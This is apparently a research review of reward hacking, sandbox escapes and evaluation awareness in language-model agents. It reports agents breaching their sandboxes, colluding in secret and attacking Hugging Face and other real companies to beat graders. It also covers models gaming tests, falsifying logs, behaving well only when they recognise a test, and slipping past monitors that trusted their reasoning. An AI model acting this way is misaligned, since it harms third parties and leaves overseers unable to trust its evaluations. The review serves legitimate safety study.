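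In one of these environments, adding a sentence that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behavior reduced Fable 5.2's exploit rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same sentence reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. A low exploit rate in a test that the model can recognize as a test may therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

The trend across OpenAI's models is harder to trace because fewer tests compare several of them under the same conditions. GPT-5.5 had a slightly smaller drop than GPT-5.4 in Jain's experiment. But when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same setup, and METR did not consider its scores a reliable measure of its capabilities.

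GPT-6.2 Astra then exploited flaws in 0.8 percent of cases in tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan, compared with 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tests, which included 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

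These rates differ widely between models, but they don't show whether capability is the cause, since the models also come from developers with different training methods. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its safety tests it had built after training, and warned that finding no failures doesn't prove a model reliable in other settings. If a test resembles the training, a model may score well only because it learned to avoid one particular exploit.

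### Understanding what the user wants

A stronger model may also exploit flaws less because it better understands what the user wants. *SpecBench* offers this explanation for its smaller gaps. A capable model can infer from the description and the visible tests how the whole program should work, so it is less likely to write a separate shortcut for each test.

Some of the cheating on impossible tasks seemed to depend on unclear instructions. Zhong and colleagues first told models to follow the description, pass all the tests and leave the tests unchanged, though the tests contradicted each other. Under loose instructions like these, GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the altered contest problems. When instructed to stop and explain any faulty test, it cheated on 1 percent. With the stricter prompt, o3 cheated on 33 percent.

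Letting agents end an attempt by asking for a person's help also reduced cheating. In the tasks with real bugs, agents normally received feedback and had to keep trying after a failure. When they could ask for help instead, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Some of the original cheating may therefore have come from pressure to submit something.

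However, clear instructions do not always prevent reward hacking. Rogero's review includes a 2025 METR test in which the original reward-hacking rate was 80 percent. Asking the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended raised the rate to 95 percent, and telling it not to cheat left it at 80 percent. The lowest rate for any of the five wordings was 70 percent. Rogero also reports that models sometimes mention an instruction in their written reasoning and then break it.

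Thaman found that models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72 percent of their exploits, often as more efficient. The models may have misunderstood the purpose of the task, or understood it but prioritized finishing. Written reasoning may also leave out what led to a decision.

More capable models don't necessarily understand users better. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but poor at working out what the user wants. This is one reviewer's impression. The model's low exploit rate in Gray Swan's tests doesn't necessarily contradict it, because those tests looked for specific exploits such as tampering with a scorer. A model could avoid those and still write answers that a grader would rate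 more highly than a user would.

### More complicated exploits

Rogero concludes that more capable models exploit flaws in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they exploit flaws more often. Rogero's review cites conflicting findings from SpecBench, Zhong and colleagues, and Jain, along with the effect of task difficulty.

The evidence for greater sophistication consists mainly of examples. Early agents slid along the ground or hovered in front of a camera. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark its question came from, searched online for the benchmark's files and tried to decode the answers. It succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen others. In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. The next month, OpenAI models attacked other organizations'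 computer systems, apparently to get test answers.

Newer agents have more tools and face better-protected tests, so a longer exploit may partly reflect a harder obstacle. A model from 2022 without internet access could not have searched for an answer key even if it could have decoded one. Shetty and Jain (2025) reported a growing number of exploits on tasks that require agents to speed up existing programs, but they also introduced an automatic detector for them. Better detection can make exploits seem more common or elaborate than before.

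The same problem affects repairs. After Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub commands during training, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. A simpler agent might not have looked for another route. Zhong and colleagues found a similar limit when they stopped agents from changing test files. This worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but GPT-5 and o3 also used methods that left the tests unchanged, such as returning a different answer the second time a test called the same function.

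## Agents that reached beyond their sandbox

Unlike a simulated cheetah, which can at worst crash its physics program, a language-model agent works on a real computer and can affect other people's systems if its sandbox fails. This happened several times in 2026, most seriously while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their models could hack.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specified security flaw in a program to retrieve a secret text called a flag. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access. OpenAI left off some of the safeguards used in its public products so that it could measure the models' full ability.

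Researchers from METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research later examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to message each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

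OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used other people's accounts on several services. Separately, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on July 21, that the agents had been looking for test solutions. METR found that most of them were mainly looking for information about the grader. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to check whether they had used the specified flaw. Many of the tasks can't be solved that way, so the agents looked for ways to fool the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the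 agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

These agents did not mistake Hugging Face for a simulation. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and one agent justified it with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, but more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in. METR found no agent that tried to alert a person.

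METR's numbers are approximate. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved.

### Exploits that training had rewarded

The attack happened during an evaluation, but similar behavior had begun during reinforcement learning in May. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open without internet access, so it tried to get around the restriction. A few days later, another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file.

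Some exploits in training earned reward. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to set the time on a social media post, which the site didn't allow. It gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that such probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training reinforced it. Serious cases of unauthorized communication also increased. OpenAI believes these grew out of legitimate training in which agents worked together through an official tool.

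Broken training tasks make agents likely to learn to escape their sandbox. If a task has no permitted solution and the grader checks only the result, an agent that follows the rules always gets zero reward. Escaping then has a higher expected reward, even if it works only once in a hundred attempts.

OpenAI says only that the rewarded exploits "may have contributed" to the later attack. It didn't train a second model without those rewards for comparison, and METR's investigation didn't cover training.

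A test by Anthropic provides more direct evidence. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack and made the exploits easy, so that the result would depend on a model's willingness to attack rather than its hacking skill. None of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38 percent of runs. Training can therefore make a model willing to attack without making it more capable, at least in a simulation much simpler than the real case.

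### Real targets in Anthropic's exercises

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents, and the company later found a fourth. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organization's computers and find a hidden flag.

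The evaluation company Irregular had built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

| Model | Effects outside the exercise | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside machine, changed its settings and read one person's data | Part of the exercise |
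| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took user data from a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and deleted a user account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organizations' systems | Simulated, until it recognized a real company and stopped |

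OpenAI's agents had to defeat security measures to reach the internet, while Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open. By the time of its first report, Anthropic had reached two affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

### Mistaking reality for a simulation

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It had told the models they had no internet access, so they arguably had reason to think whatever they found was simulated. After studying the incidents more closely, Anthropic concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

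The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from its run, one at a time and without context, and the copies classified 79 percent as coming from real systems. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly identified only about 1 percent as real. Early on, the model had written that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

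Anthropic also restarted the run from just before the model committed to publishing the software, and added evidence that the system was real. The model acknowledged that the system might be real in about 88 percent of restarts, up from about 11 percent. But it still continued in roughly 45 percent of restarts, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it from publishing there, and in 22 percent of the restarts that included this statement, it looked for a simulated alternative. The mistaken belief that the system was simulated therefore explains only part of the model's behavior.

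Even an honest belief that the target was probably simulated wouldn't have justified the attack. If p is the chance that the target is real, B the benefit of acting and H the harm to a real target, acting is worthwhile only if

B > pH

In one follow-up interview, Mythos 5 estimated p at 5 percent. At that level, the attack isn't worthwhile if the harm would be more than 20 times the benefit, which here was success in a single exercise. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 2 percent or less.

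Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that the company was real but wrongly assumed that anything it could reach was part of the exercise. In restarted runs, further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of runs in which the model acted against the company from about 69 to 23 percent, and a direct instruction to stay away reduced it to zero.

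The same distinction applies to Opus 4.6's search for the answers to BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-search questions. The model correctly recognized that it was taking a test, but it treated the answer key as something it could look for. Better recognition of what is real would not have prevented this or stopped OpenAI's agents, which had correctly identified Hugging Face as real. Clearer limits might have been enough for Opus 4.7, but OpenAI's agents already had an instruction to use only the specified flaw and spent days trying to get around it.

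Training in simulated environments could teach a model that its actions have no real consequences. Anthropic found reasoning of this kind in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, where the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior because a website or application was fake. Most of these episodes came from a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution. However, biased reasoning in general did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behavior.

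### The role of capability

Capability affected how much damage the agents could do. OpenAI's agents found and used previously unknown security flaws, and METR judged that together they achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. Anthropic's models used only basic hacking techniques, but they kept working for 10 to 34 hours.

It is less clear that more capable models are more willing to cross a boundary. Anthropic tested this in two kinds of simulated task. In one, the only way to find the flag was to go outside the permitted systems, and researchers counted runs with a severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system. In the other, the model couldn't finish ordinary programming work without trying to get past its sandbox limits.

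| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1, the most capable of these models, never tried to leave its sandbox, but it took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic suspects that differences in reward hacking explain much of the variation between models, and believes that removing exploitable training environments helped the newer ones. Harmful actions were probably more frequent than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. The newer models also took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

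In OpenAI's evaluation, agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. This may be a capability effect, since more reasoning gives an agent more chances to find a way out. But task difficulty also mattered. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

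### Impossible tasks and missed warnings

Some of the agents had no good way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and then tried eight times to give up, but a configuration error had disabled the command for ending the task. Anthropic later replayed part of the internal research model's run and told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model then ended the task every time, within four turns of discovering that its target had gone down. Similarly, GPT-5 and o3 cheated much less on Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks when they could ask for help.

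The instructions and software surrounding a model also affect its behavior. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, the standard ChatGPT setup reduced a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI also missed several warnings. One of its teams noticed the messages and some unauthorized internet access in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity in an ExploitGym run, but they decided the run didn't have to stop. In early July, the agents used an internal service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on July 7.

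Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, after another alert. It had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

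Monitoring a model's reasoning can fail when that reasoning is mistaken. One of Anthropic's monitors, also a language model, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because the monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Without the reasoning, when it saw only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It has also strengthened its sandboxes and is expanding training that rewards agents for recognizing a broken task and stopping safely. Anthropic has added monitors that can block actions, set security requirements for outside evaluation companies, and included exercises with no permitted solution in its pre-release tests. But a model that treats these exercises as simulations is correct, so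 its behavior in them may not predict what it would do to a real company.

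## How a model can pass safety training by recognizing the scenario

A safety scenario is a staged situation that developers use to test or train how a model behaves when it could gain from misbehaving. An exercise with no permitted solution is one example. A model that can tell the situation is staged can behave well in it without becoming any safer in real use.

### The parts of a safety scenario

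*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research. The model under test acts as a research assistant inside an AI company and has to improve, change or monitor an AI model. A second language model, the evaluator, plays the user and makes up the results of tool calls. The test runs in a version of Petri, an open-source tool for such tests. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether the work would change the tested model, and whether the model worked alone or with a user.

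| Part | In the sabotage scenarios | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Invented situation | A research job at an AI company | Higher stakes than in everyday work |
| Simulated user and tools | Messages and tool results from the evaluator | Oddly convenient tools, or results that look fake |
| Tempting wrong action | Doing the research badly on purpose | A task that obviously invites misbehavior |
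| Grader | A language model that looks for sabotage, with people checking the cases it flags | Any hint of a score |

In a test, the grade goes into a report. In safety training, it becomes the reward.

The typical flaw in a safety training scenario is any cue that sets it apart from real use. Such a cue is a flaw even if the tools and the grader work perfectly.

### Two policies with the same reward

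"Behave well" and "behave well when this looks graded" earn the same reward in every scenario that looks graded. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the cases it takes for real and in none of those it takes for tests. If it recognizes a share r of the tests, then

measured misbehavior = (1 − r) × 10%

When r rises from 20 to 90 percent, the misbehavior rate the developers measure falls from 8 to 1 percent, but the rate in real use stays at 10 percent as long as the model never mistakes real use for a test. The developers could mistake the measured drop for a large improvement.

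Training can therefore lower the measured rate of misbehavior from 8 to 1 percent in two ways. It could reduce the model's misbehavior in seemingly real cases from 10 to 1.25 percent, or it could raise the share of scenarios the model recognizes as tests from 20 to 90 percent. Both changes earn the same reward.

Training also has fewer chances to correct a model that recognizes more scenarios. In 1,000 scenarios, the model that recognizes 20 percent of them misbehaves about 80 times, and the grader can penalize it each time. The model that recognizes 90 percent misbehaves about ten times. If it recognized every scenario, it would never receive a penalty, and more training of the same kind would not change what it does in real use.

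After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may respect limits much better, or it may be better at recognizing this kind of test. In Astra's system card, OpenAI advises readers to interpret the absence of failures alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

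A robot policy that tests for a simulator bug and doesn't find it usually goes back to the intended behavior, which is safe. A model that looks for signs of a test and finds none may instead go back to the unwanted behavior, because training seldom penalized that behavior when the signs were missing. A robot that depends on a missing bug also tends to fall over or get stuck, so its developers notice, whereas a model that falsifies a log in real use may leave one that looks normal.

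### Recognition and model size

If larger or more capable models recognize more scenarios, the same safety test becomes less informative with each generation. Researchers often use linear probes to study whether a model recognizes tests. They give the model pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting ordinary use, and record the activity in each layer. The average difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt gives a direction, and a new prompt's score is its position along that direction. Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random test prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

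*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied probes to 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, it used the layer where the probe worked best and measured how far the AUROC was from 0.5. This distance grew with model size, roughly following a power law.

However, some model families contributed only one or two sizes. The main analysis left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because of concerns that their training data included test data. Larger models also tend to have more layers, so picking the best layer gives them more chances to score high by luck.

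Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, looked more closely within model families and found no common power law. Among six sizes of Qwen 2.5, the best AUROC rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion, and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. Manek also checked whether the models had memorized the test questions and found no sign that they had.

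Probes may not show whether a model uses the difference between test prompts and other prompts, because a model can represent a distinction without using it. In Manek's study, the smallest Llama model had the highest AUROC, 0.87. But when it was asked directly whether a prompt came from a test, only 51 percent of the answers that Manek's program could read were correct.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters the question directly. The AUROC of the models' answers rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. The best model reached 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people in an earlier study.

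Much of this ability to tell tests from ordinary requests came from recognizing the format. Nayan and colleagues also varied format and purpose separately, so that some ordinary requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual. The score of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters then dropped from 0.68 to 0.51, about the level of guessing. A policy that behaves well only when graded can still use format to detect grading, but developers can remove format cues more easily than cues that come from the situation itself.

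The most capable models are closed, so outside researchers who want to know whether a model recognizes a test mostly have to ask it or read its reasoning. The two methods can show opposite trends. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. But the share of cases in which the model said unprompted that it might be in a test fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent.

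How often models say they are being tested can't by itself show whether more capable models recognize tests more often. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models, although it is less capable than the company's recent Opus and Mythos models. In its report on the more capable Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's awareness of tests and reasoning about grades were significant and "not always verbalized".

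### Reasoning about the grader

A model can adapt to a test without deciding whether it is in one, just by reasoning about what somebody is likely to check. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) calls this metagaming, after the tabletop-game term for using knowledge from outside the game. The term covers any reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that goes beyond the scenario's own story, whether or not the reasoning is correct.

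The study followed a training run that contributed to o3 and came before any safety training. The run rewarded capability and included no alignment scenarios, but the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model wasn't simply saying this on every test. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

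Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In one scenario, the model has to record measurements that exceed a limit and may be tempted to falsify them. Metagaming became steadily more common in this scenario, while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model also began to search its environment for a grader, so its actions changed as well as its reasoning.

How often a model mentions a test also depends partly on what it could gain by thinking about one. In another scenario, the model learned that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions would prevent its deployment, and it reasoned about the test more often as training went on. This increase didn't occur in a version where scoring below the threshold prevented deployment, which gave the model no reason to do badly on purpose.

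As metagaming increased, misbehavior in several alignment scenarios stayed about as common or became more common. One possible reason is that a model can recognize a test and still guess wrong about what the grader rewards. It may decide, for example, that the test rewards following instructions regardless of the consequences.

Safety training can correct a model's guess about what the grader rewards without changing why the model behaves as it does. Suppose a model falsifies a log because it thinks the grader rewards a clean record, and it receives a penalty. It could learn not to falsify logs, or it could learn that this grader rewards honesty. The model would avoid the penalty either way, but the second lesson may be a smaller change for a model that already reasons about graders. OpenAI raises the possibility that a model could pass alignment training by learning the second lesson.

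The table compares the model at a late stage of capability training with the released o3, which had also gone through alignment training.

| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehavior, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| Deliberately failing questions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

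The apparent success in the last row has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to be honest for its own sake or not to write down its reasoning about the grader. OpenAI could not yet tell which. It also warns that penalizing such reasoning directly may only teach a model to hide it.

Reinforcement learning also made such statements more common in OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, compared three of its training stages. The model mentioned tests about equally often after learning from example answers and after learning from preferences between answers, but much more often after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

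### Recognition that a model doesn't mention

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having another model search the written reasoning for statements such as "this looks like a test". This gives a lower bound on awareness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says this of its own figures, which were mostly no higher on safety tests than on ordinary prompts.

Outside researchers may see even less, because some companies show users only a summary of a model's reasoning. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a grader found clear awareness of a test in 5.1 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts but in only 2.6 percent of the summaries.

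Probes don't reliably show whether a model has recognized a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open models they studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and a prompt's probe score hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test.

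That weak link could mean that the models recognized tests without saying so, or that the probes detected something else. Donnelly and colleagues tried to settle such questions by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and not to mention this belief in its reasoning. They then looked for patterns in the network's activity that would predict the symbol.

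The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts, and the best readings from two other methods had medians of 0.72 and 0.63. On one set, none did clearly better than guessing. This weakens the evidence from the power-law study, because a probe that separates two sets of prompts may not show which prompts a model recognizes.

The trained model recognized exam questions far better than safety tests. It marked 99.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU as tests, but only 5 percent of the harmful requests in a safety benchmark. When told in its instructions that it was in a test, it marked 94 percent of those requests. These rates come from one model that learned an artificial habit, so they may not apply to others. But the gap between exam questions and safety tests shows that an overall recognition rate could be misleading for safety training, where only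 the safety scenarios matter.

### Effects on behavior

Recognizing the scenario matters only if the model changes its behavior in response. Fable 5.2 exploited flaws far less often when given a sentence stating that it was in a benchmark, but the sentence hardly changed the behavior of Fable 5.1, a closely related model.

Nayan and colleagues added sentences to harmful requests that either mentioned that a grader would assess the answer or described the situation as real. Averaged over 35 open models, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the requests without an added sentence, 13.2 percent when the prompt mentioned a grader, and 12.2 percent when it described the situation as real. The models were thus at least as careful when told the situation was real as when told about a grader, whereas a model that behaves well only under test would be less careful.

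Treating a situation as unreal can even make a model less careful. In a separate experiment, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model clearly refused 16.5 percent of requests presented as real and 10.7 percent of the same requests presented as hypothetical. Mythos 5 reasoned similarly when it published malicious software in what it thought was a simulation. When a model like this recognizes a test, the results overstate how dangerous it is in real use. Safety training could still go wrong, because it would mostly correct behavior that the model shows only when it thinks a situation is unreal.

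Another kind of experiment changes the model's internal activity. Researchers had found that shifting this activity away from patterns associated with tests also made models refuse less, which suggested that models refuse because they recognize tests. Feng and colleagues examined this link in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They identified the 5,000 neurons, or individual units of the network, whose activity changed most when the model wrote about being tested, and held them at their ordinary average. Across the models and benchmarks in the study, models had stated that they were being tested in 12.6 to 51.8 percent of answers. After the change, they did so in at most 1.4 percent.

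Refusals by QwQ-32B also fell, but the missing statements accounted for only 4 to 10 percent of the drop. About half came from losing the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. Because the same neurons contribute to both the statements and refusal, switching them off weakens refusal even if the model's beliefs about the test play no part. Earlier experiments of this kind may therefore have overestimated how much recognizing a test affects behavior.

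Donnelly and colleagues cite conflicting results from experiments that edit the written reasoning. In one, adding or removing statements about a test changed how often models took covert actions. In another, which used open reasoning models, these edits had little or no effect on the answers. A statement can also follow from a decision the model has already made, in which case deleting it does not change the decision.

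When a model recognizes that it is being tested, the results can be impossible to interpret, whether or not recognition changes its behavior. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often talked about being tested.

### Measuring realism

Developers can respond by making scenarios harder to recognize, but they need a way to measure progress. Counting how often the model spontaneously mentions being in a test gives a lower limit on recognition. Asking the model whether it was in a test probably gives something closer to an upper limit, since the question directs its attention to the cues. Souly and colleagues questioned a model about an interaction it had just read as its own, and also showed it two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test.

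Souly and colleagues also distinguished two sources of suspicion. One is the environment, such as a simulated user who doesn't write like a person. The other is the task, since few people really ask a model to reduce another model's instinct for self-preservation. To separate the two, they summarized tasks from records of real programming work at the Institute and had the evaluator simulate them from scratch.

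On ordinary tasks, the models did little better than guessing at telling the simulation from the real records, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. But they could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the work was unusually sensitive, and imitating the software better doesn't remove that cue.

A model's suspicion that a task is a test does less harm if the same task also occurs in real use. If people ask a model to retrain AI models both in tests and in real use, a model that becomes suspicious of such requests will be suspicious in both settings, and the test will still predict its behavior. If such requests occur only in tests, the request alone is enough for the model to distinguish the test from real use.

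Souly and colleagues found no case of the four models sabotaging the research. People who reviewed cases the grader flagged found only false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

Counting how often a model mentions a possible test is difficult because the evaluator can go back and try again from an earlier point, and often does so after the model brings up a test. Looking only at the final attempt would make the scenario seem more realistic than it was, so Souly and colleagues also reported mentions averaged over all attempts. By that measure, without written reasoning, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7 percent of cases, compared with 26.5 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Yet the preview was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognizing tests when asked.

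*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called the realism win rate. A copy of the tested model compares a simulated transcript with a real one and picks the more realistic one. The win rate is how often it picks the simulated transcript. If it can't tell the two apart, it picks the simulated one half the time.

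To raise this rate, the researchers had the evaluator write four drafts of each move. A copy of the tested model criticized every draft twice, and another copy chose the version that looked most like real use.

| Tested model | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, refined drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

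All the refined scenarios remained far from 50 percent. These models are newer than those in the Institute's study, but the lower rates don't prove that recognition has improved, because the tasks and the real transcripts also differed.

The models also behaved differently in the more realistic scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 refused in the standard scenarios, where the harm was obvious, but in the realistic ones it went along with harmful steps hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic scenarios, rarely taking drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, which it had sometimes done in the standard ones. Making the scenarios more realistic changed the temptation as well as the cues, so these results don't show how much of the difference came from recognition.

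### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can start from real conversations instead of invented situations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying information, and cut each conversation off after a user message. A newer model then wrote the next reply, and a grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehavior.

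When asked to classify these conversations and traditional tests, GPT-5.2 identified between 98.9 and 100 percent of the traditional tests, depending on the type of test, and wrongly classified 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests. It seemed to recognize the tests from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. If the model in the earlier example could recognize tests this accurately, it would misbehave in at most about 0.1 percent of them and in about 9.5 percent of real conversations.

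The simulated conversations were much harder to distinguish from real use than traditional alignment tests were. Their rates of classification when asked, stated awareness of alignment tests, and metagaming were all within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic. In traditional alignment tests, metagaming was more than 500 times as common as in real traffic.

The method also predicted real behavior better than an older method based on prompts that had caused trouble before. When the frequency of a kind of misbehavior changed by at least half between models, the newer method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the older one. This comparison covers only disallowed content, since the older method had no prompts for other misbehavior. Some of the newer method's predictions were still far off. GPT-5.4 pretended to search the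 web while using the browser as a calculator 21 times as often as predicted, probably because the test setup didn't fully match the real product.

Agents that use tools are harder to test this way, because their next step depends on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools. When that model had little information, simulated runs passed for real ones in 11.6 percent of comparisons. When it had the original transcript, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5 percent, almost exactly what guessing would give.

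Real conversations seldom contain the dangerous temptations that safety scenarios are built around. If a serious failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. Developers can invent the rare situation instead, but the model may then recognize it as a test. Old conversations also can't include opportunities that only a more capable model will have, such as access to systems that no earlier model could use.

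## Whether safety training carries over to other situations

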